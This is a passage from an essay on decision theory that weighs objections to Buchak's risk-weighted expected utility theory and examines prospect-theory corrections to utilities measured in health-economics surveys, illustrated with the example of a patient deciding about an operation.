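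In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of case into an argument for independence. He assumed that a choice at any point in a tree should depend only on what can still happen, and that two trees offering the same final prospects should lead to the same result. Anyone who meets both conditions in every possible tree must obey the independence axiom. Raiffa's two-stage tree relied on similar assumptions. In the same year, Peter Wakker added that anyone who violates the axiom and foresees their own later choices will sometimes want to avoid free information. By contrast, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has to turn away free evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

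Mark Machina replied in 1989 that Hammond's first condition assumes what it should prove. A person who cares about the whole spread of results has no reason to forget the risks already run when halfway through. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. On Machina's view, Rhoda can likewise keep tickets 12 to 100 in mind after learning that none of them has won, and take the million.

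The mother is plainly being sensible, because a draw is fair. An expected utility theorist who describes outcomes as Broome does can count a treat won in a fair draw as a different outcome from a treat handed over. But it is harder to see why the 89 losing tickets should matter to someone who now has only money to think about.

Edward McClennen's 1990 defence rests on the benefits of commitment. A person who adopts a plan and sticks to it gets the result they wanted at the start, and need not pay anyone to hold them to it. Johan Gustafsson and others reply that when the time comes to choose, either Rhoda still prefers the gamble, and acts against her own preference, or she has come to prefer the million, and no longer has the preferences that needed defending. McClennen's supporters can accept that she acts against her preference, because people keep promises they would rather break and few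 would call them irrational for it.

R. A. Briggs strengthened the case against sophisticated choice by adding a bonus. Suppose Rhoda receives something worth 0.005 for looking, whatever happens next. If she looks, she will gamble, and the gamble with the bonus is worth 0.9951, so she still refuses to look and ends up with the million without the bonus. Yet she could have looked and taken the million plus the bonus, which is better in every case.

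Buchak replies that this better plan was never available to sophisticated Rhoda, because the earlier Rhoda cannot choose the million on the later one's behalf. Sophisticated choice makes sense only for someone who regards their later self much like another person, whose decisions they can influence but not make. The two selves are then like players in a game who each do their best and still reach a result that both dislike, and on the usual view neither player is irrational. If instead a person is a single agent over time who can settle a whole plan at once, Rhoda should choose resolutely, and she gets the bonus. Buchak does not decide between these pictures, but she admits that supporters of her theory must, because they cannot combine sophisticated choice with norms that apply to a person over time.

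The reply is consistent, but the comparison with two players offers Rhoda limited reassurance, because two players have separate interests, whereas Rhoda is one person and goes without the bonus herself. An adviser who accepts Buchak's theory would have good reason to recommend resolute choice, but the client might not be able to carry it out.

Joyce's example of two bookmakers raises the same issue. Jacob has Rhoda's risk function and values money in proportion to its amount. One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a 30 per cent chance occurs. The ticket is worth only 0.3² = 9 cents to him, so he declines. A second bookmaker offers him 50 cents for the same ticket. Taken alone, selling it means a 30 per cent chance of losing $1, which Jacob counts as a loss of 1 − 0.7² = 51 cents, so he declines that too. If he had accepted both offers, he would have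 made 40 cents with no risk.

Buchak answers that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should consider them together, and he will then accept both. If he doesn't know about the second, he misses out on some money through ignorance. This answer works, and Rabin and Weizsäcker's result about dominated combinations shows that expected utility maximisers often need it too.

Some recent work questions whether refusing evidence is a fault. Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow argued in 2019 that looking for the answer to a question is worthwhile only as a way to make one's act depend on that answer. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Salow argued in 2020 that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be right even when the aim is to have accurate beliefs. A critic may take this as another reason to doubt that such caution is rational.

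### Can expected utility absorb the attitude to risk?

Pettigrew (2015) argued in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. His blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) explains the method. In Buchak's sum, each level of utility has a decision weight, which can be written as the probability multiplied by a correction factor. The method applies that factor to the utility instead. The new utility belongs to an outcome together with the option that produced it.

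In the coin bet, the win has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25, so the factor is a half and the new utility of winning is 50. The expected value of the new utilities is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25, the same as Rhoda's valuation. Buchak had tried something similar and found that it gave conflicting results when two outcomes were equally good, since either could come first in the ranking. Pettigrew avoided this by treating all equally good outcomes together, and Buchak concedes that his method works.

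Her remaining objection is that the new numbers make no sense as utilities. One example is an option with three possible results, which Rhoda values at 4.14.

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Original utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pettigrew's utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Original utility minus 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Pettigrew's utility after the change | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

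Pettigrew's utilities initially rank the best result below the worst. Subtracting 3 from every original utility changes none of Rhoda's preferences, because the zero is arbitrary, but it makes Pettigrew's utilities rank the best result above the worst. If there is any fact about how Rhoda ranks these results, Pettigrew's utilities cannot reliably reflect it.

The objection is a good reason not to read Pettigrew's numbers as a record of what Rhoda wants, but it is less useful for criticising her choices. Both philosophers allow the same preferences over money, so independence no longer rules out Allais's choices on either account. Pettigrew keeps the formula, but it now prohibits much less than it did.

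Another of his arguments would count against Rhoda herself. It treats the value of an option as an estimate of how well the option will turn out. Suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or take a certain 50, and each bet pays 100 or 0. The expected utility of each option is 50, but Rhoda values each bet at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0, so her estimates are sure to be worse overall, with squared errors that add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250, compared with 50² + 50² = 5,000 for expected utility.

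Buchak replies that a decision theory should rank options and need not predict their results. Rhoda takes the certain 50, which no other option dominates. She would also reject a measure that gives errors about good and bad results equal weight. Pettigrew's argument therefore works only for someone who already thinks that to value a gamble is to estimate its result. That view is natural, and Buchak accepts that giving it up is a disadvantage.

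### When every outcome is itself a gamble

A million dollars is not valuable for its own sake, and a person who receives it may still fall ill or lose a child. Expected utility theory can still treat the money as a single outcome, with a utility equal to the average over all the ways that life with it might go. In Buchak's theory, replacing several outcomes with a single value can change the value of the whole option. Suppose three outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. Rhoda, who squares the probability of getting at least a given utility, values the option at (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If she first replaces the two lower outcomes with their combined value of 0.25, she values the option at only 4/9. To apply the theory correctly, she has to list outcomes that include everything she cares about.

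Thoma and Weisberg (2017) recalculated Allais's problem on those terms in *Risk writ large*. They replaced each sum of money with a bell curve of possible lives. The curves are centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The "certain" million is now worth about 0.887 to Rhoda and the gamble about 0.900, so she gambles. In the second problem she still prefers the chance of $5 million, so both choices now maximise expected utility.

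Thoma and Weisberg tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ, with x up to 10, and found none that restored Allais's choices. The choices did return with a standard deviation of 0.1 and x between about 2.05 and 2.9. But with a spread that small, life with the million would almost certainly not turn out worse than one now expects life without it to be. They also consider such functions too cautious, because even Rhoda, whose utility is proportional to money, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

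The first of Buchak's two replies changes the model. She reduced the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.3, and gave life with the million a long tail of bad possibilities and life without it a long tail of good ones. With these changes, Rhoda makes Allais's choices even when the spread is set as high as 0.17. Buchak's two critics answered in 2020 that 0.17 is a scale parameter, and that the standard deviation of the skewed curve is only about 0.106. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is then about 1 in 3 million, far below most adults' chance of dying within the year.

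Her second reply is better. People treat Allais's problem as a thought experiment in which the money stands for something valuable in itself and nothing else is uncertain. Their reasoning about that problem is sound, and her theory accounts for it. If they should be thinking about whole lives instead, they have misapplied sound reasoning, and the theory correctly does not support their choice.

This protects the theory but reduces its practical importance, because people always have other risks in their lives. Thoma and Weisberg point out that, by Buchak's own account and given some plausible assumptions, people who follow her theory and people who maximise expected utility will choose similarly once they consider complete outcomes. An adviser might then use expected utility as a good and much simpler approximation, even if Buchak is right about what rationality permits.

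In 2024 the philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson proposed a different weakening of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a theory in which a person's attitude to risk may vary with the utility at stake. It also satisfies betweenness, the condition that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting chance choose between them. Rhoda violates betweenness. She is indifferent between a certain 25 and the coin bet on 100 or 0. But if a second coin decides which of the two she gets, she has a 25 per cent chance of 100, a 50 per cent chance of 25 and a 25 per cent chance of 0, which is worth 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75 to her. She would therefore give up utility to stop a coin from choosing between two options she likes equally. Buchak can say that the second coin adds to the spread of outcomes, but her view seems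 less intuitive here than in Allais's problem.

### Two kinds of weighting

Even if all of Buchak's replies succeed, they defend Rhoda's weights, which differ from those Tversky and Kahneman measured. Given ten equally likely prizes, Rhoda attaches a weight of 0.01 to the best and 0.19 to the worst, with the weights rising steadily in between. The 1992 formula for gains overweights both ends, attaching 0.186 to the best prize, 0.288 to the worst and only about 0.05 to the sixth best.

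The difference appears in the four kinds of bet that make up the fourfold pattern. For each bet, the table compares the sure amount that the median student in 1992 found as good as the bet with the amount that Rhoda would accept instead if her utility were proportional to money.

| Bet | Average result | Median student | Rhoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $0.25 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $90.25 |
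| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$9.75 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$99.75 |

Rhoda is cautious in every row, so she would buy insurance but never a lottery ticket. The students were cautious only in the middle two rows.

Changing the details of her function would help only a little. Any power function, including hers, gives the same ratio between the weights of 80 and 100 per cent as between those of 20 and 25 per cent, so it cannot explain why the majority choice reverses from Problem 3 to Problem 4. Other convex functions can, such as r(p) = (e²ᵖ − 1)/(e² − 1), which produces both majority choices even if utility is proportional to money. But any convex function gives a 0.1 per cent chance at most half the weight of a 0.2 per cent chance. It therefore cannot explain why most people in Problem 8 preferred the smaller chance of 6,000 to the larger chance of 3,000,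 unless the utility of 6,000 is more than double that of 3,000.

Buchak defends Allais's choices on the ground that people may care more about how things go in the worse cases. That reason does not support choosing the 6,000 lottery ticket in Problem 8, where both options almost certainly pay nothing and concern for the worse cases favours the one that pays slightly more often. Her evidence that people stand by their choices comes from problems like Allais's, so it does not show that they would stand by this one. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask people whether they still want the 6,000 after discussing the mystical feeling about luck that Raiffa blamed for the choice.

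Only her general argument, that the parts of a gamble interact and each person must decide how much the better and worse results count, could support the second kind of weighting. Her formula allows any r that never decreases, including one that is steep at both ends. Someone who wanted both protection from the worst and a real hope of the best, even after seeing what they would have to give up for them, could defend such a function as Rhoda defends hers. This weighting would then be permissible, but not recommended. The argument would not cover people who overweight a small chance because they cannot tell it from a slightly larger one. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, diminishing sensitivity, is closer to this case.

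The argument also does not extend to prospect theory's separate treatment of gains and losses. Buchak's r applies to outcomes ranked once, from worst to best, regardless of the reference point. Under prospect theory's 1992 formulas, a person facing the $300/$500 pair weights the even chance of ending up $500 richer at 0.421 when the problem is framed as gains and at 0.546 when it is framed as losses.

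## Using prospect theory to correct measured utilities

An adviser who rejects Buchak's theory and wants clients to maximise expected utility still has to measure their utilities. The usual way is to ask clients about gambles, but their answers will reflect loss aversion and probability weighting, whether or not either is rational. In a 1977 report on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that their findings undermined attempts to infer utilities from preferences but also suggested ways to improve the procedures for doing so.

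Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, worked out one such improvement. Decision analysts had been using expected utility theory twice, first to turn a client's answers into utilities and then to calculate the best decision. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker kept it for the calculation but used prospect theory to interpret the answers. Most research on their proposal concerns health, because health services often rely on utilities measured in surveys.

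### Three ways to measure a utility

An analyst wants to know the utility of 20 more years in good health, on a scale where 40 more years in good health has a utility of 1 and immediate death has a utility of 0.

In the probability equivalence method, which health economists call the standard gamble, the analyst fixes the sure outcome and asks the client for a probability. For example, the analyst might ask what chance of 40 years of life, with death as the alternative, would be exactly as good as a certain 20 years. If the client says 79 per cent, the 20 years have a utility of 0.79 under expected utility theory.

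In the certainty equivalence method, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks which sure outcome is equally good. A client who has just answered 79 per cent should say that a 79 per cent chance of 40 years is as good as 20 years for certain, because the two questions involve the same comparison and differ only in which quantity the client supplies.

People do not answer the two kinds of question consistently. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, put both kinds to 65 economics students in Murcia, at least a week apart. In one question, the median student judged 13 years in impaired health to be as good as a gamble with a 58 per cent chance of 13 healthy years and immediate death otherwise. When the students later saw their own gambles again and had to say how many years in impaired health would be equally good, the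 median answer was 17 rather than 13.

John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker had compared the two methods in 1985, in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. They designed a consistency test that people should pass even if they weight probabilities, as long as they do so the same way in both questions. They too found that probability equivalence gave systematically higher utilities.

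A shift in the reference point can explain the difference. In the probability question, the sure outcome stays the same while the chance varies, so people tend to treat the sure outcome as what they already have. Dying is then a loss, and they want a high chance of the better outcome to make up for it. In the certainty question, the gamble stays the same, and people seem to measure from death, which makes every outcome a gain. If a client fits the 1992 formulas for decision weights and loss aversion, and has a utility proportional to years of life, the 20 years have a utility of 0.5, but the client will ask for a 79 per cent chance in the first question and about 24 years in the second.

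The tradeoff method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published in 1996, avoids the problem by making the weights cancel. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases. Treatment A gives 10 years if it is the first disease and 9 if it is the second. Treatment B gives only 5 years for the second disease, and the patient says how many years it would have to give for the first to be as good as A. Say the answer is 15. The analyst then raises A's 10 years to 15 and asks again, and this time the patient says 22. The same sacrifice, 9 years reduced to 5, offset both improvements. With w for the weight of the better outcome, the two answers mean that

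w[u(15) − u(10)] = (1 − w)[u(9) − u(5)] = w[u(22) − u(15)].

Going from 10 years to 15 therefore adds as much utility as going from 15 to 22, whatever w is. One drawback of the method is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake carries over. The method also needs an outcome that the analyst can vary finely, such as money or years of life, and a single state of health can't be varied that way.

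### The correction

With Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's formula, the simpler questions can still be used. Suppose a person is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, so expected utility theory gives u(x) = p.

Now suppose that x is the reference point. The best outcome is then a gain of 1 − u(x) and the worst a loss of u(x). Keeping x is worth 0, and the person is indifferent, so the gamble must be worth 0 too:

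w⁺(p)[1 − u(x)] − λw⁻(1 − p)u(x) = 0.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Solving for u(x) gives

u(x) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

If the person does not weight probabilities and λ is 1, this reduces to p. The formula leaves out prospect theory's S-shape around the reference point. Gains and losses are both differences in u, except that losses are multiplied by λ.

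Take someone who asks for a 90 per cent chance. With the 1992 parameters, w⁺(0.9) = 0.712, w⁻(0.1) = 0.170 and λ = 2.25, so

u(x) = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65.

Loss aversion and probability weighting contribute about equally to the correction. Correcting for loss aversion alone would give 0.80, and for probability weighting alone, 0.81. The correction is largest for answers around 75 per cent and almost disappears for very low ones.

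| Stated probability | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected utility | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

If people measure from death in certainty equivalence, the corrected utility of the sure outcome is w⁺(p). This reconciles the two answers of the client with 20 healthy years. The stated 79 per cent now gives 20 years a utility of 0.50, and the second answer gives 24 years a utility of 0.60, as it should if utility is proportional to years.

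### What it does to a medical choice

A woman in constant pain might say in a survey that she would risk an operation that either cures or kills only if the chance of a cure were at least 90 per cent. If she later falls unconscious, her doctor may have to decide whether to perform such an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success. If the doctor takes her answer at face value, life in pain has a utility of 0.90, which exceeds the operation's expected utility of 0.80, so the doctor should not operate. But the utility corrected using prospect theory is only 0.65, which means the doctor should operate.

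But the survey question was almost the same as the real decision, and she said she would refuse. To operate, the doctor has to believe that her answer misrepresents what she wants, and that she asked for 90 per cent because the question made her dwell on losing the life she had. A doctor would need very good evidence to act on that belief.

More often, a health service uses the answers to choose between treatments. It multiplies each year of life by the utility of the person's health to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, and compares treatments by their cost per QALY. Suppose a drug removes the same pain for ten years and costs £35,000. With the uncorrected utility of 0.90, the drug adds 10 × 0.10 = 1 QALY. With the corrected utility of 0.65, it adds 3.5 QALYs at £10,000 each, and a health service might well pay for it. But the correction also gives the health service less reason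 to fund a treatment that keeps someone alive for ten years in that pain, because the benefit falls from 9 QALYs to 6.5.

### Does the correction make the answers agree?

Fifty-one people took part in the 2001 experiment. Two refused to make the tradeoffs, and Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker left out one more. Each of the other 48 gave six tradeoff answers, five certainty equivalents and five probability equivalents. Under expected utility theory, the certainty equivalents and probability equivalents implied systematically different utilities. The correction removed these discrepancies using the 1992 parameters, which came from choices about money. The agreement is more impressive because nobody had adjusted the parameters to produce it.

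The same parameters did less well in Murcia. Bleichrodt and colleagues used five methods, of which three compared a sure outcome with a gamble and two compared one gamble with another. In a comparison of two gambles, for example, a student might say what chance of 38 healthy years was as good as a 35 per cent chance of 38 years in the impaired state. That state involved some problems with walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The table gives its utility, calculated from the median answers about 38 years on the assumption that utility is proportional to years of life.

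| What the student had to supply | Expected utility | Corrected with 1992 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, against a sure outcome | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Sure outcome, against a gamble | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Best outcome of a gamble, against a sure outcome | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Probability, against another gamble | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Best outcome of a gamble, against another gamble | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The correction brings the first three utilities much closer together. But it separates the last two, which agreed without it, because the students overweighted small probabilities less than the 1992 formula implies. It also reverses the original discrepancy, so certainty equivalence now gives a higher utility than probability equivalence.

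Bleichrodt and colleagues made 60 comparisons, covering every pair of methods for two health states and three lengths of time. Under expected utility theory, 44 showed a significant difference. Under prospect theory, 33 did with the 1992 parameters, and only 15 did with parameters fitted to the students' own answers. The last result makes prospect theory look better than it is, because the fitted parameters were the ones that made the methods agree best. But a similar fit of rank-dependent weighting without a reference point still left 40 significant differences, so the reference point seems to matter here.

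The two gamble-against-gamble questions suggest a simpler remedy. If people answer such questions consistently with expected utility theory, an analyst could ask only those and would not need to estimate anyone's loss aversion. The choice of question can make a large difference. In one earlier study, which Bleichrodt et al. (2007) cite in the journal version of the paper, the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure.

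### Do corrected utilities predict anything?

Agreement between methods is a weak test, because two methods can give the same wrong number. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, ran a stronger test with the Murcia students. The students ranked five health gambles and also chose between pairs of them. After excluding 19 students who did not always prefer a longer life, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues checked which utilities predicted the answers of the other 46.

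The corrected utilities were about 0.25 lower than the uncorrected ones and gave better predictions. One gamble offered an even chance of 17 years in the impaired state or immediate death. It should have been among the most attractive of the five gambles according to the uncorrected utilities, but the students on average ranked it last. Prospect theory gave the best predictions for 48 per cent of the students and expected utility for 13 per cent.

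This supports prospect theory as a description, but it only partly tests the 2001 proposal. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues predicted the choices by combining the corrected utilities with decision weights, whereas an adviser who follows Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would combine them with plain probabilities. A second part of the experiment comes closer to the proposal because it involved no risk and so no decision weights. The students ranked sequences such as nine years in one impaired state, four in a worse one and four in good health. The researchers predicted the rankings from the number of QALYs, and the corrected utilities did no better than the uncorrected ones. The most accurate utilities came from the time trade-off, a riskless method in which people say how many healthy years are as good as a longer period in poor health, though its lead was mostly too small to be significant.

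The time trade-off usually gives lower utilities than the standard gamble. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) tried to close this gap by correcting for loss aversion, probability weighting and the curvature of utility, which they measured for each of 97 students in Rotterdam. For the mildest health state, which involves slight problems with walking and usual activities, the average utility was 0.75 by the standard gamble and 0.67 by the time trade-off before correction, and 0.51 and 0.49 after. The gap also disappeared for the two other states. It remained when they used standard formulas for the curves instead of each student's measured points.

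The corrected figures agree, but they are hard to believe. A utility of 0.51 implies that someone facing 20 years with slight difficulty in walking should accept a 49 per cent risk of immediate death to cure it. The official Dutch value for the same state is 0.876. Part of the difference comes from the sample and method, because the students' uncorrected answers were already low. But the correction moved them further from the Dutch value. Lipman and colleagues call for more validation before anyone relies on such numbers.

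### Is there a true utility underneath?

Correcting measured utilities assumes that people have true utilities to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, deny that economists are entitled to this assumption. "Preference purification" is the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues count the 2001 method of Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker as an econometric form of it, because that paper treats people's underlying values as consistent and attributes inconsistent answers to deficiencies in the measuring instruments, which fail to "tap perfectly into the clients' values".

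Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning should lead to preferences that fit the axioms. They imagine someone with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control who walks into a cafeteria. This person could still be more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter, and letting a choice depend on what catches the eye is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning.

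Another of their examples shows that the correction assumes loss aversion is a bias. In an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Dividing $7.12 by a λ of 2.25 gives $3.16, so prospect theory explains the gap very well. The correction would then treat $3.12 as the mug's real value and the rest as bias. But the data are equally consistent with people undervaluing a mug until they own it, and setting λ to 1 assumes that they don't.

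The same is true of the decision weights. Setting them equal to the probabilities assumes that Buchak is wrong. It also removes the caution of a client like Rhoda, as well as the caution of someone who has misread the question.

Hausman replied in the same journal. He questioned the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also questioned the view that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. For Hausman, a preference is a judgement that takes into account everything a person thinks relevant, so it can be mistaken. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, though well-being does not consist in satisfying them.

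This lets a doctor use the correction without believing in an inner agent. The doctor is asking what would be good for the patient, and may discount an answer that exaggerates the importance of a loss. But the doctor needs evidence that the answer does exaggerate it, perhaps from how patients feel after such losses, and a disagreement between two survey methods doesn't provide that evidence.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by appealing to what it calls structural rationality. People are rational in this sense if their attitudes fit together, however they reasoned, so purification does not require a hidden reasoner. This answers the charge of bad psychology. But as with Savage's two choices, the inconsistency alone does not show which of a Murcia student's answers, 13 years or 17, should be corrected.

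Bell and colleagues called pre-existing utilities a "Platonic myth", but thought an orderly utility function could sometimes be "usefully fabricated" to guide a person's decisions. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended corrected utilities only when an analyst cannot work through the inconsistencies with the client. Their proposal is compatible with Bell and colleagues' view if a corrected utility is read modestly, as a forecast of what the client would have settled on in such a discussion.

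Researchers could test such a forecast by correcting one set of answers with a formula, taking the same people through their inconsistencies in an interview, and comparing the results. None of the experiments in Murcia and Rotterdam made this comparison.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed a more cautious approach, which Infante and colleagues also discuss. It sets aside choices that people made when they could not process the information properly, follows the rest where they agree across contexts, and leaves the matter open where they conflict. In that spirit, the doctor treating the woman in pain could operate if the chance of a cure were above 90 per cent and decline if it were below 65 per cent. Between the two, the woman's answer would not settle whether to operate, and the doctor would have to find out more about her, for example from her family.

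### Does prospect theory describe this patient?

Someone who accepts that measured utilities should be corrected can still doubt that prospect theory is the right theory to use. Harrison and Ross (2017), in *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory*, reviewed earlier work and ran their own experiments. They conclude that people differ in how they choose under risk. Expected utility theory describes some choices, they find, and rank-dependent weighting without a reference point describes more of the remaining choices than cumulative prospect theory does.

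Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, complain that many researchers estimate only some of the theory's parameters or borrow them from earlier studies, as the 2001 correction does. They estimated the full set from the choices of undergraduates and MBA students who faced real gains and losses. In the published version (2023), they conclude that the theory must explain such data much better if anyone is to take it seriously. The Murcia results are more favorable to the theory in health, where the reference point improved the fit considerably. Choices between small sums of money may not be a good guide to choices in which one outcome is death.

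For the woman who asked for a 90 per cent chance, the utility of life in pain depends heavily on which theory describes her. If she maximises expected utility, it is 0.90 and her answer needs no correction. If she weights probabilities but has no reference point, it is 0.71. Under prospect theory, it is 0.65 if she took her present life as the reference point and 0.83 if she took good health.

Her own loss aversion matters as well. The middle half of Lipman and colleagues' students had a λ between 1.00 and 3.52. With the 1992 weights and her present life as the reference point, that range alone would put the utility anywhere from 0.81 to 0.54. The operation has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the doctor's decision could depend on which figure is right, and a single survey answer cannot show that.
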